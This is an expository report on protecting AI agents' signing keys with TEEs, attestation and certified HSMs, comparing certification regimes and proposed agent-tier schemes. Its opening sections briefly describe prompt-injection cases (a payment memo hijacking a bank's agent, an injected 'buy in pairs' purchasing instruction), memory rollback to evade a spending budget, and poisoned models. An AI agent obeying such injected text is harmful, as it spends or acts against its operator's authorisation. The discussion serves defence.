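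Attestation does not prevent prompt injection, though some of its advocates overstate what it can do here. *Trust Is the Next Bottleneck* (2026), a slide deck for a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit, cites a case in which instructions in the memo of a one-cent transfer hijacked an AI agent at the bank Bunq. It calls this attack "impossible" under its proposed design because the route by which text reaches the agent is attested and sealed. However, the malicious memo arrives by that same route, and a TEE protects it like any other input. The deck's appendix acknowledges that an attested agent can still fall for prompt injection.

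A better use of the TEE is to protect fixed rules that the model can't change. In one of Omega's test cases, an attacker uses text to tell a shopping agent that guitars must always be bought in pairs. A rule outside the agent permits only one call to the purchasing function, so the second purchase fails. The manufacturer's list of delivery addresses would protect against the forged quote in the same way. If the list were inside the measured image, an intruder on the server couldn't delete it without losing access to the key. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting whether the observed actions of an agent on a supercomputer fit its authorised job. This is closer to what a relying party wants to know, but someone must turn each job into constraints that software can check.

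An attacker can also replace the agent's stored memory with an older copy, even if it is encrypted. Suppose the agent has a weekly budget of 20,000 euros and records its spending in an encrypted file. An attacker who controls the disk can't edit the file but can restore Monday's copy on Friday. The approved runtime would still have the correct measurement, but it would approve another week's worth of orders. To prevent this, Omega numbers its records with a counter that can only go up, and rejects a file whose number is too low. Of the seven systems that Forough and colleagues compare in detail, none fully guarantees that evidence and results are current, and only one fully protects the confidentiality of memory.

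### Remote models and outside tools

Many agents send their prompts to a model that another company hosts. The manufacturer's enclave would then contain the runtime but not the model's weights. Its measurement could show that the runtime contacts a particular provider, but not which model answered, and the provider might replace the model without changing its name. To show which model answered, the provider would have to run the model in its own TEE and let the manufacturer's runtime verify its attestation before sending a prompt. This would still not reveal tampering during training, because a poisoned model's hash is as stable as any other model's.

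External tools pose a similar problem. A website where the agent looks up bearing prices is outside the TEE, and its answers can be wrong or malicious. Attesting the website's software would help against an impostor but would not make the prices accurate. The TEE also can't protect data once the agent sends it to an outside service.

Attestation is harder still for longer chains. For example, the procurement agent might delegate a search to a second agent, which calls a tool on a third company's server. Forough and colleagues point out that current attestation mostly connects one verifier to one TEE, and that no TEE architecture can natively combine the evidence from such a chain. Even if each machine passed its own check, the evidence would not show that the final action stayed within what the manufacturer originally authorised.

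### The TEE and the HSM compared

An HSM performs a small set of operations on keys, whereas a TEE runs almost any program and can report which one it loaded.

| | HSM | TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Code inside | The maker's firmware, sometimes with small customer programs | Whatever the operator loads, from one function to a whole operating system |
| What it can attest | On some models, that a key is in the device and can't leave it | Which code and configuration the hardware loaded |
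| Effect of a software flaw | The command set is narrow, so there are fewer places for one | A flaw in any loaded program may expose the key |
| After a restart | Keys remain in the device | Memory is empty, so the program must obtain its key again |
| Physical protection | Often sensors that trigger erasure of the keys | Usually that of an ordinary server |
| Check on the caller | A password, certificate or cloud credential | The operator's own code decides what to accept |

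Buyers can also usually choose an HSM model that a laboratory has certified, but no hardware laboratory has examined the customer code that a TEE's attestation covers.

There are two main ways to combine HSMs and enclaves. In the AWS example, HSMs protect the master key, and KMS releases the agent's signing key to an enclave that passes attestation. The enclave can then sign without contacting KMS again, but the key stays in the enclave's memory the whole time the agent runs, and anyone who defeats the enclave can copy the key.

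Alternatively, the signing key can stay in the HSM permanently, and the attested program receives only the password for using it, so the runtime no longer has to read that password from an ordinary file or vault. Someone who breaks into the TEE could steal the password and request signatures, but could not copy the key.

The second arrangement takes more work on AWS. KMS can require a matching enclave measurement for operations such as decryption and key generation, but not for signing. The manufacturer would therefore have to use KMS to release the password for a separate HSM, then have the enclave log in to that HSM over an encrypted connection. If the manufacturer wanted another company's key service to check the enclave directly, that service would have to process AWS's format. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* is a guide to building such checks for ordinary virtual machines.

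### Measured overheads

Encryption and isolation reduce speed, by almost nothing in some recent measurements and by more than a third in others. The difference depends mainly on how efficiently the software communicates with the GPU.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), who work at the company Confidential.ai, ran the same models with protection on and off on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Calculations on the GPU ran at nearly full speed, but each instruction the CPU sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, a 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 such instructions for each step of text generation, so protection added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Software that bundles the instructions avoids most of this delay. With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them adds further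 overhead that bundling doesn't remove.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested an older GPU on Google's cloud. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models, measured relative to the lower throughput with protection on. Relative to normal throughput, the baseline Asad and Grunseid use, the losses are 15% and 17%. Secure Boot, which blocks unapproved software at startup, was off during the tests, so they do not claim that the setup was fully secure.

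| Hardware | Workload | Cost of protection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four B200 GPUs, Intel TDX | Serving MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), tuned software | About 1.5% of throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200 GPUs, Intel TDX | The same model, tuned software | About 3% of throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200 GPU, Intel TDX | Serving Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% of throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
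| Eight B200 GPUs, Intel TDX | Training models of just over 40 billion parameters | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One H100 GPU, Intel TDX | Serving Mistral-7B | 15% of throughput; 22% longer wait for the first token | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100 GPU, Intel TDX | Serving Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17% of throughput; 28% longer wait for the first token | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100 GPU, AMD SEV-SNP | Agents doing web tasks with Llama 3.1 8B on Omega | 7% more time per turn than in ordinary virtual machines, 36% more than in containers | Bodea and colleagues |

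Even the tuned results depend on the workload. In Asad and Grunseid's tests with eight GPUs, the loss rose to about 14% when the model produced short answers of 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For a similar system with one H100, Wang and colleagues suggest initially reserving 15–25% extra capacity, then measuring the real workload.

None of these figures includes the time to measure and attest an agent, and only the Omega row includes the time to start one. In Omega's tests, a separate confidential virtual machine took about 18 seconds to boot. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6, while each request's input and output added about 0.2 seconds. These delays would hardly affect a procurement agent that runs for weeks, and if it uses a remote model, its own server also avoids the GPU overhead. They would be a serious problem for a cloud platform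 that starts a new agent for every request. Omega avoids much of the delay by running many agents inside one confidential virtual machine and reusing measurements of the parts that haven't changed.

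## What it means for hardware to be certified

People often run together three claims about secure hardware:

- A laboratory tested this design against a published standard, which makes the hardware certified.
- This particular device is genuine and has loaded this code or holds this key. The device attests to this with a signed statement.
- An authority vouches, by issuing a certificate, that this public key belongs to this agent.

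An agent's certificate, a device's attestation and a product's certification can each be valid without the others. The procurement agent could have a valid certificate while its key is stored in a plain file. A genuine processor can attest to a runtime that no laboratory has examined. A supplier that wanted all three assurances would have to trace the agent's certificate to a trusted authority, verify the device's signed statement, and look up the device's model and firmware version in a public register of certified products.

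### FIPS 140-3 and its four levels

In the United States, that register belongs to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The program validates products against FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. A module is the hardware, software or firmware that does the cryptography, inside a boundary the vendor defines. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and government reviewers check the laboratory's report. The technical requirements come from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, as NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* explains.

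The laboratory checks, among other things, that the module implements approved algorithms correctly, tests itself at startup and can erase its keys. The standard groups its requirements into 11 areas, and a module's overall level is the lowest level it earns in any area.

| Level | Physical protection | Who can use it | Typical product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary components, or none for software | No login required | Software library |
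| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering | Anyone who logs in to a permitted role | Network equipment |
| 3 | Strong enclosure; opening a cover erases the keys | Individually identified users | Network HSM |
| 4 | Detects intrusion from any direction and erases the keys | Individually identified users with more than one login factor | A few high-end HSMs |

Level 1 doesn't require hardware. In the database of NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, certificate 5581 is for a software library for Go programs. It lists physical security as "N/A" and includes a caveat that there is no assurance for keys loaded from outside. A procurement agent that used this library and kept its key in ordinary memory would still be using FIPS-validated cryptography. A rule meant to require hardware therefore has to name a level, and perhaps a separate level for physical security. Apple, for example,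 has submitted the key store in its chips at Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*.

Validation covers only what is inside the module's boundary. According to NIST's *Validated Modules*, NIST does not assess the supply chain or the vendor's reputation and ownership. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), an unsigned blog post, adds that nobody examines the application that calls the module or the people who hold its operator cards.

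Even the code that starts the device may be outside the boundary. Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins* gives the example of U-Boot, an open-source startup program that several validated modules use in some form. Researchers at the security company Binarly, which the post's author advises, found flaws in how U-Boot reads a firmware image while checking its signature. The public record usually shows that a device contains a vendor's version of U-Boot, but not whether the vendor fixed such flaws.

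The certificate also applies only while the operator runs the module in its approved mode. 808bits quotes an unnamed sales engineer saying that over 90% of one HSM maker's FIPS customers switch this mode off. That is hearsay about a single company, but auditors should still check the setting.

### The end of FIPS 140-2 and the queue for its successor

Many HSMs now in service have certificates under the older FIPS 140-2. NIST's schedule moved all of these certificates to its Historical List on 22 September 2026. A revoked certificate no longer counts as compliance, but US agencies may keep using a module whose certificate is historical and may buy more for existing systems. They should not put it in new systems. An agent launched today is presumably a new system, even if it shares an HSM with older applications, so a rule for agents would have to state whether a historical certificate is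 enough.

Replacement certificates take a long time. After the laboratory finishes testing, NIST collects a fee, makes a quick first check and puts the report in a queue, according to NIST's *Modules In Process*. Reviewers then send comments to the laboratory, which may have to test again. On 23 November 2026, 183 modules were somewhere in this process, including versions of Entrust's nShield, Thales's Luna and the HSMs behind AWS KMS. (A product on the list may already have a certificate for another version.)

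NIST officials said in early 2026 that the last 30 validations had taken an average of 348 days, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). They had cut the backlog from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, and eventually want validation to take days. One Intel module that reached the final stage in May 2026 had spent at least 341 days on NIST's list of modules in process, 250 of them waiting for a reviewer, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

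Lawlor (2025), in a presentation from a testing laboratory, predicted that the queue would disappear by mid-2026. The number of modules in process has fallen from 236 in September 2025, but a few storage drives on the November list had been waiting for review since 2025.

Laboratory testing adds to these times. A version of the encryption library OpenSSL with post-quantum algorithms came out in April 2025 and received its certificate about 19 months later, according to Hurst's *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (2026). ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that a full validation takes 18 to 30 months and costs US$200,000 or more. It also says that almost two years pass before review begins, which no longer matches NIST's account.

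In 2024, NIST tried to shorten its validation queue by issuing interim certificates, which last two years instead of five. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024) explains that reviewers examined these modules less rigorously. Two FIPS 140-3 certificates at the same level may therefore reflect different amounts of scrutiny.

Buyers who want certified hardware with post-quantum algorithms have few options for now. Of the 854 FIPS 140-3 records that Hurst had collected by December 2026, 23 covered at least one of the two main post-quantum standards, and only six of those were for HSMs.

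### Common Criteria and European wallets

Common Criteria is an international framework for evaluating security products of all kinds. FIPS 140-3 sets the same requirements for every module at a given level, but under Common Criteria the vendor writes its own security claims in a document called a Security Target. A laboratory then evaluates a specific version and configuration of the product against those claims.

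A vendor could pass certification by claiming very little. To prevent this, governments and industry groups publish protection profiles, which are standard sets of threats and requirements for one type of product, such as smart cards or HSMs. A buyer can insist that the vendor's Security Target conform to a particular profile.

An evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7, indicates how thoroughly a product was evaluated, not how strong it is. At EAL4, which is common for HSMs, the laboratory studies the design and some of the source code. A plus sign means the laboratory did extra work, often a more determined attempt to break the product. An "EAL4+" label means little without the Security Target, because the extra work might concern a feature that the agent never uses.

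*Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026) is an interview with Mariia Bakhtina of Masaryk University, whose team matched certified products with known vulnerabilities. Excluding smart cards, about 6 in 10 of the vulnerabilities became public after the certification date, so buyers could not have learned of them from the certification documents.

The European Union is building on Common Criteria for its digital identity wallets, phone apps that hold official credentials. Regulation 2024/1183 requires every country's wallet to be certified, under national schemes until a common European one is ready. The wallet's keys must be kept in a secure device, which can be a chip in the phone, a separate card or a remote HSM. The Commission's detailed rules normally require the software that manages those keys to pass the toughest grade of Common Criteria attack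 testing.

A wallet certificate lasts at most five years and depends on a vulnerability assessment every two years. If the provider doesn't fix a known vulnerability in time, the certification body must cancel the certificate. The scheme also links certification with attestation, because the provider issues a signed statement about where a wallet keeps its keys. A scheme for agents could copy both features. But the wallet rules assume that a person approves each use, and certifying a wallet doesn't establish that the service asking for data is honest.

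### Which Trusted Execution Environments have certificates

For the TEEs that cloud servers use, the validations under way cover cryptographic parts, not the isolation that keeps a hypervisor out.

NIST's November list named 174 modules and withheld the names of nine more. None of the 174 names refers to Intel SGX or TDX, AMD SEV-SNP or AWS Nitro Enclaves. Sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* shows that AMD had the cryptographic coprocessors of two chips in review in mid-2026. A certificate for one of these coprocessors would confirm that it encrypts correctly, but not that the hypervisor cannot access a confidential virtual machine's memory. NIST's *IUT List*, which covers modules still at the laboratory, includes a networking module from AWS's Nitro family but not Nitro Enclaves.

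FIPS 140-3 would be a poor fit for TEEs because it covers algorithms and keys rather than isolation. Common Criteria can cover both, and laboratories have used it to certify several phone TEEs against a protection profile from the industry group GlobalPlatform. That profile starts from EAL2, a lower assurance level than the EAL4 common for HSMs, and instead of a company's agent, phone TEEs run small programs that the phone's maker approves.

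For server TEEs, the closest substitute for certification is an expert review. Google's engineers examined Intel TDX before its release and in 2023 reported ten confirmed vulnerabilities, which Intel fixed. Such a review may find more than a certification laboratory would, but it has no pass mark or expiry date, and a supplier's software can't look it up in a register.

A rule requiring "a certified HSM or TEE" would therefore be easy to apply to HSMs but hard to apply to server TEEs. The rule could instead accept attestation from an uncertified TEE, or require the signing key to stay in a certified HSM while the TEE runs the surrounding code.

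### When the secure version is not the certified one

Suppose the pump manufacturer's HSM has a Level 3 certificate for firmware 4.2. Researchers find that a malformed command lets anyone who can reach the device over the network run their own code on it. The vendor releases firmware 4.3 within two weeks, but the certificate still lists 4.2. The pump manufacturer must choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a fixed version that no laboratory has tested.

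NIST treats the certificate as the benchmark for a compliant configuration, but it also strongly recommends patching. It leaves each organisation to decide whether to patch, because NIST says it has neither the information nor the authority to decide for them.

An expedited process for fixing published vulnerabilities can shorten the gap. According to atsec's *Zen or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance*, under FIPS 140-2 the laboratory ran the tests relevant to the patch, NIST waived its fee, and the existing certificate was updated to include the new version but kept its expiry date.

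Few vendors seem to keep their certificates current. Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code* reports that 324 of 415 validated modules, or 78%, had no recorded public update after their first validation. Some of these modules may have needed no fix, and some vendors may have released patches without revalidating, so not all 324 necessarily contain known flaws. In a comment on the post, Peter Hesse blames the rules, under which a vendor can avoid another costly validation by leaving a bug unfixed.

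FedRAMP, the US program that approves cloud services for government use, generally prefers that providers remove a known vulnerability rather than keep the validated version of a module when they can't do both. Its *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) allows providers to use a validated module's "update stream", meaning its later patched versions, although any algorithm that an update adds doesn't count as validated. Bouncy Castle (2025), which makes cryptographic libraries, responded to the earlier policy by offering customers patches before revalidation.

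The same choice would arise if the supplier's software checked the manufacturer's HSM automatically. The device's signed statement would list firmware 4.3, which is not in the register. A strict check would reject orders from a manufacturer that had installed the patch and accept them from one that hadn't. A more sensible rule would accept patched versions of a certified module, set a minimum version after a serious flaw is found, and give the vendor a deadline for revalidation.

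Sometimes the certification process introduces a flaw. In 2019, Yubico disclosed that some of its FIPS-certified security keys left data from the required startup self-tests in the memory used for random numbers. For the first signatures after power-up, up to 80 of the 256 bits of the secret number $k$ were predictable. An attacker who collected several such signatures might be able to work out the private key. The ordinary consumer models didn't have this problem. Customers can't update a YubiKey's firmware, so Yubico had to replace the affected devices.

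### Earlier rules that required hardware keys

#### Code-signing certificates

Software publishers sign their programs so that Windows and other systems can identify the publisher. In early 2022, hackers leaked two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates and their private keys, and criminals soon used them to sign malware. The rules at the time allowed most publishers to keep their signing keys in ordinary files.

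The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certification authorities and software makers, sets baseline requirements for code signing. Since 1 June 2023, these have required every publisher to generate and keep its signing key in hardware certified to at least FIPS 140-2 Level 2 or Common Criteria EAL4+. Before then, the rule applied only to publishers with "extended validation" certificates, which involve stricter identity checks.

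The certification authority must obtain evidence before it issues a certificate. It can ship the publisher a device with the key already inside, verify a signed statement from the publisher's own device, or rely on an auditor who watched the publisher create the key. It can also accept the publisher's internal IT audit or a report of its cloud settings. Both are weaker evidence because they depend more on the publisher's honesty.

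There is little public evidence on whether key theft has fallen, but signed malware has continued. In September 2023, the security company Trend Micro reported more than 30 malware samples signed with extended validation certificates, whose keys had to be kept in hardware even under the old rule. In March 2025, the news site BleepingComputer reported that criminals were signing malware through Microsoft's Trusted Signing service, which keeps its customers' keys in Microsoft's own HSMs. The criminals didn't need to copy any key because the service signed the malware for them.

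#### Qualified signatures in the European Union

EU law gives a qualified electronic signature the same legal effect as a handwritten one. To make one under Regulation 910/2014, which has applied since July 2016, the signer must use a certified signature creation device. Bodies chosen by the member states certify these devices, mostly against Common Criteria protection profiles, and the Commission publishes a list of certified devices.

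The signer's certificate contains a machine-readable statement that the key is in such a device, so the recipient of a signature can check compliance automatically. The recipient still has to trust that the authority checked the device properly before including the statement. The certificate Sharif proposes for agents does not contain this statement.

In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University and elsewhere found a serious flaw that certification had missed. An Infineon software library generated RSA keys with a hidden pattern, which allowed an attacker to calculate some private keys from the public ones. The library was in products certified under both FIPS 140-2 and Common Criteria at EAL5+. Estonia had issued about 750,000 identity cards with the affected chips, and that November it suspended the cards' certificates until holders updated them. The authorities knew of no case of anyone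 exploiting the flaw. Since a 2024 amendment, signature devices have been subject to the same time limits as wallets.

A qualified signature must belong to a human being who controls the key. A qualified electronic seal, which belongs to a company, is a closer model for the procurement agent. A company can apply seals automatically, and they require the same kind of certified device as signatures.

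#### NIST's highest login level

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* grade logins to US government services by authenticator assurance level (AAL). The 2017 edition required a hardware device at the top level, AAL3. A device that combined two login factors, such as a key and a PIN, needed FIPS 140 validation at Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security, the same grades Apple has sought for its key store. The 2025 edition requires a non-exportable private key at AAL3, which excludes passkeys that sync between a user's phone and laptop. An agency can show compliance by issuing the devices itself or checking a signed statement of the device's model when a user enrols.

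The best evidence of an effect comes from Google, which has a similar rule. Google told the journalist Brian Krebs in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had suffered a confirmed takeover of a work account since it began requiring physical security keys in early 2017. Much of this protection comes from the login protocol, which ties each signature to the genuine website's address so that a fake site can't use it. Attackers have since turned to stealing session cookies, which a website issues after a successful login and which work for anyone who holds them.

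In 2024, the security company NinjaLab showed it could extract a private key from a YubiKey 5 by measuring the device's electromagnetic emissions during signing. The flaw was in an Infineon library and had gone unnoticed for 14 years through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. The attack required specialist equipment and physical possession of the device, so users were still much safer with the key than without it.

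AAL3 also requires users to show that they intend to log in, usually by touching the device. A machine that pressed the button for an unattended agent would defeat the purpose of this requirement.

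## Which agents the proposed rules would cover

Proposals for AI agents apply only to certain agents, so they first have to specify which ones matter enough to need secure hardware. The older rules for code signing and government logins don't need this step because they apply to an act, whoever performs it.

Six works published in 2026 include a scale that could determine which agents the rules would cover, but the scales measure different things. On one scale, "Level 3" means that an agent has permission to spend money. On another it means that the agent can plan several steps, and on a third that it has a key inside an enclave. Several of the works use the vocabulary of technical standards, in which "must" marks a requirement, "should" allows exceptions for good reasons, and "may" leaves the choice open.

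### Grading the agent by risk or authority

The Coalition for Secure AI ties hardware requirements to an agent's tier more directly than the others do. Its controls become stricter as the agent becomes more capable or can reach more sensitive resources.

| | Low-risk resources | High-risk resources |
|---|---|---|
| **Low capability** | Answering public questions: a narrow, short-lived service account | Reading sensitive data: attestation of the environment, and credentials for one task at a time |
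| **High capability** | Automating low-impact internal work: short-lived tokens and monitoring for unusual access | Financial operations, system administration, personal data: short-lived identities, continuous checks and human approval |

The Coalition rates an agent's capability by its autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 0 is a fixed script, and levels 1 and 2 include chatbots with canned replies and rule-based ticket routers. At level 3, an agent plans several steps within one domain, with review. Level 4 agents pursue a goal and adapt as conditions change, and level 5 agents have broad authority to make their own decisions. Agents at level 3 and above count as high capability. The example for level 3 is an invoice-processing agent, so the threshold is low, and many office agents with access to payments or personal data belong in the top class.

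Agents in the top class should keep their keys in a TEE or secure enclave, backed by attestation evidence. The Coalition outlines the usual attestation exchange, except that the TEE creates its own key and the attestation service issues a short-lived credential for that key. In the AWS example, the enclave recovered the same long-term signing key after every restart. Under the Coalition's procedure, a thief who extracted a key would have little time to use it before its credential expired.

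The Coalition's wording varies in strength. One of its core principles is that agents doing higher-assurance work must attest their code at runtime. Later, it says that high-risk agents "should" at least attest their platform, and its lifecycle requirements call for these agents to use strong attestation only "where feasible". An operator whose cloud provider offers no TEE could reasonably conclude that it is exempt.

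It is also unclear whether an HSM would be enough. The recommendation for the top class mentions only TEEs and secure enclaves, but under the rules for creating identities, a standalone agent gets its key from a TPM or HSM. The Coalition does not ask for certified hardware of either kind. (One of the paper's two editors works at Intel, which makes one of the TEEs it lists.)

The paper's worked example is an invoice agent that pays small bills automatically. It receives short-lived credentials for three systems, and a sample rule lets it pay up to 5,000 to approved suppliers if its risk score is below 70. As a financial agent at autonomy level 3, it belongs in the top class. But the example leaves out where the agent's key is stored, and a developer could follow it closely without using any secure hardware.

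Sharif grades an agent's authority, meaning the actions it may take. Each level includes the permissions of those below it:

- **Level 0, unknown:** read and monitor.
- **Level 1, registered:** search, summarise and send alerts.
- **Level 2, verified:** create and update records, send messages and call other services.
- **Level 3, trusted:** pay, purchase and approve purchase orders.
- **Level 4, critical:** delete data, deploy software to production and make large payments, each with a person's explicit approval.

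Sharif's preference for hardware key storage is the same at every level, so it applies equally to an agent that only reads status pages and one that can delete a production database. At level 4, the human approver may also use a physical device that signs a receipt for each decision with a key that nobody can extract. The same device may serve as a kill switch. Both uses are optional, since a software approval system is also acceptable.

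The relying party can read the level in the agent's certificate but has limited reason to trust it. The certification authority must check that the request came from a platform acting for the named organisation, but it need not judge whether the permissions make sense for the agent. Sharif acknowledges that an attacker who took over a platform could obtain certificates with inflated levels, and suggests that authorities watch for sudden increases in requests for levels 3 and 4. A separate set of labels records how thoroughly the authority checked the agent and its operator, but Sharif doesn't require a more thorough check for a higher trust level.

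### Grading the protection of the key

Three other proposals grade where the key is stored. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a worldwide registry of agents, modelled on the one for internet domain names, and defines five hardware tiers. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes security protocols for interactions between agents and defines three tiers of key protection. Ganesan defines four assurance levels, AL0 to AL3.

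| Where the key is | Drake | Zou and colleagues | Ganesan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file | Declared (lowest) | Tier 1 | AL0 |
| Operating system's keychain, without hardware isolation | Declared (lowest) | Tier 2 | AL1 |
| TPM | Sovereign (highest) | No exact match | AL2 |
| Smart card or USB security key | Portable (second) | No exact match | AL2 |
| Intel SGX enclave that also contains the agent's runtime | Enclave (third) | Tier 3 (highest) | AL3 (highest) |

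Drake has one more tier, "virtual", between enclave and declared. It covers virtual TPMs, which a hypervisor supplies to the virtual machines it runs.

In the table, Drake ranks TPMs first, while Ganesan ranks enclaves first. They disagree because Drake is mainly trying to stop one person from creating thousands of agents that appear independent. A TPM is a physical chip with a certificate from its maker, so each new identity requires another chip. Drake ranks enclaves lower because their makers' attestation systems vary, and for some enclaves the registry would have to accept a key when it is first presented, without proof of its origin. Virtual TPMs rank lower still because whoever runs the hypervisor can create as many as they like.

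Ganesan is concerned with theft and tampering. A TPM keeps the key from being copied but leaves the software that calls it exposed, while an enclave protects both. Neither ranking is wrong, but a supplier that asked for "the highest tier" would get different hardware depending on which ranking it meant.

Drake's five types of hardware and Zou and colleagues' three tiers both omit the network HSM, the most heavily protected of the common options. A network HSM would meet Ganesan's definition of AL2, because it is dedicated secure hardware that does not protect the host's software.

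Zou and colleagues call their second tier "hardware-backed", but it includes the Windows data-protection service DPAPI, which normally derives its keys from the user's password rather than from a chip. They also say that the private key never leaves its trust boundary in any tier, but in tier 1 that boundary is a file permission, which doesn't stop other programs running under the same account from reading the key.

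To be useful to a supplier, a tier has to be visible from outside. Drake's registrars would check a TPM's certificate back to its maker and then send a challenge that only that chip can decrypt. They would then include the resulting tier in the agent's login tokens. Ganesan includes the assurance level in every signed request, after a verifier has assessed the hardware's evidence. In the design by Zou and colleagues, the registry signs an identity card:

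$\text{AIC} = \text{Sign}_{\text{GAR}}(\text{DID}_{\text{agent}} \parallel K_{\text{pub}} \parallel S_{\max})$

GAR is the registry, $\text{DID}_{\text{agent}}$ is the agent's identifier, $K_{\text{pub}}$ is its public key and $S_{\max}$ is the largest set of permissions the agent may ever have. The formula has no term for the protection tier, so a company can use the tier to plan its own security, but a supplier learns nothing from it.

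None of the three proposals specifies which agents need which protection. Zou and colleagues leave that to the company deploying the agent and treat both TEEs and HSMs as optional. Drake and Ganesan each leave it mostly to relying parties. Drake suggests that a high-security financial service might accept only TPMs and smart cards, while a public chat service might accept everyone and limit how fast lower tiers can send messages. Ganesan's example policy is that publishing software "requires AL2 and human approval".

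Drake also warns against treating the tier as a measure of trustworthiness. An agent with a software key and years of good behaviour deserves more trust than an unknown agent with a new TPM.

Drake's is the only one of the six schemes that involves certification, and the requirement applies to chip makers. To have its devices accepted, a maker must show that they have passed an evaluation under Common Criteria, FIPS 140 or an equivalent. An operator would comply by buying an accepted chip. But Drake specifies no level, and the body that would keep the list would have wide discretion over what counts as equivalent. That body did not exist when the draft came out. Until someone sets it up, the shared registry can't open, and organisations can only issue identities under their own domain names. Drake's company, 1id.com, appears in the draft's examples as one such issuer.

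### Limits first, hardware last

Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, surveys 317 works on agents that handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken payment is usually irreversible. An appendix sets out four levels that grade the controls around signing:

- **Level 0:** the agent has the private key and can sign anything.
- **Level 1:** rules on the blockchain itself limit how much the agent can spend and which programs it can call.
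- **Level 2:** a separate policy engine also examines each transaction, and the system simulates the result before signing.
- **Level 3:** signing also takes place in an HSM or TEE or through multi-party signing, and high-value actions need approval from several parties.

Each level requires all the controls below it, so an agent with an HSM but no spending limits would fail to reach even level 1. This order is sensible because a spending limit reduces the damage whether an attacker steals the key or tricks the agent, while an HSM does little against trickery. Of the six authors, only Algithami explicitly accepts multi-party signing as an alternative to secure hardware, so a company could reach the top level with key shares on ordinary servers.

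But the levels only describe the controls a system has and don't specify which ones it should have. Algithami's sample settings for a cautious agent allow transactions of up to $10,000 and require simulation. The settings for an active trading agent allow up to $100,000 and turn simulation off to save time. The trading agent uses multi-party signing, a level 3 control, but without simulation it doesn't qualify for even level 2. The agent with ten times the transaction limit would therefore have the lower rating, which the scheme allows.

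### One procurement agent on six scales

Suppose the pump manufacturer keeps its procurement agent's key in the TPM of its own server. The runtime that enforces the 5,000-euro limit is an ordinary program outside any TEE.

| Scheme | Where the agent ranks | What the scheme asks of its key storage |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI | Autonomy level 3; high capability and high risk | It should be in a TEE or secure enclave, with attestation |
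| Sharif | Level 3 of 0–4 | Hardware preferred, and a TPM is enough |
| Drake | Sovereign, the highest of five tiers | Nothing more, unless the supplier insists |
| Zou and colleagues | No exact match; tier 2 is closest | Whatever the manufacturer chooses |
| Ganesan | AL2 of AL0–AL3 | Whatever the supplier's policy requires |
| Algithami | Roughly level 1 of 0–3, by analogy | Nothing more, unless the manufacturer wants to claim level 3 |

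If the manufacturer moved the key and the runtime into an SGX enclave, the agent would rise to the top of Ganesan's scale and fall from first to third on Drake's. It would stay at Sharif's level 3 because its permissions would not change. Authority and key protection can change independently.

Suppose the manufacturer leaves the key where it is and raises the agent's spending limit from 5,000 to 50,000 euros. A hardware rule for powerful agents should take this increase into account, but only the Coalition's scheme might. It lists financial operations in the top class regardless of the amount, so on a strict reading the agent should have had an enclave from the start. But a manufacturer could have argued that 5,000-euro orders were low-impact work that needed only short-lived tokens. That would be harder to argue at 50,000 euros, and if the agent moved to the top class, the scheme would recommend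 a hardware-backed key.

Under Sharif's scheme, the increase might require a person's approval rather than a device. Large payments belong to level 4, but Sharif doesn't define "large". If the manufacturer or the supplier considers 50,000 euros large, a manager must approve every such order, and raising the agent's limit has no benefit. If they treat the orders as ordinary purchases, the agent stays at level 3. The preference for hardware is the same in both cases.

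The agent's place on the other four scales would not change. A supplier could write a policy that requires Ganesan's AL3 above a certain amount, or a similar policy using Drake's tiers, but each supplier would have to choose its own threshold. Algithami's level 3 requires several parties to approve high-value actions, but this requirement applies only to operators that already claim that level.

A working rule would need a scale for agents, a scale for keys, and a table matching the two. For example, it might require AL2 for agents at Sharif's level 3 and AL3 for those at level 4. Only the Coalition provides such a match, and only for a single class of agent. Operators also classify their own agents, and they have a reason to choose a cheaper class.

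### What governments recommend

Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly wrote the guidance on AI agents that the Australian Cyber Security Centre published. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

This advice conflicts with the idea of a special regime for high-tier agents. The Coalition recommends hardware-backed keys for agents that handle money, administer systems or process personal data, but the six agencies would rather nobody deployed most of these agents yet. The Coalition considers ordinary short-lived credentials enough for the low-risk agents that the agencies do accept, so a company that followed both documents would rarely need secure hardware for an agent. Companies already use agents for riskier work, however,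 so the Coalition's advice applies to many real systems.

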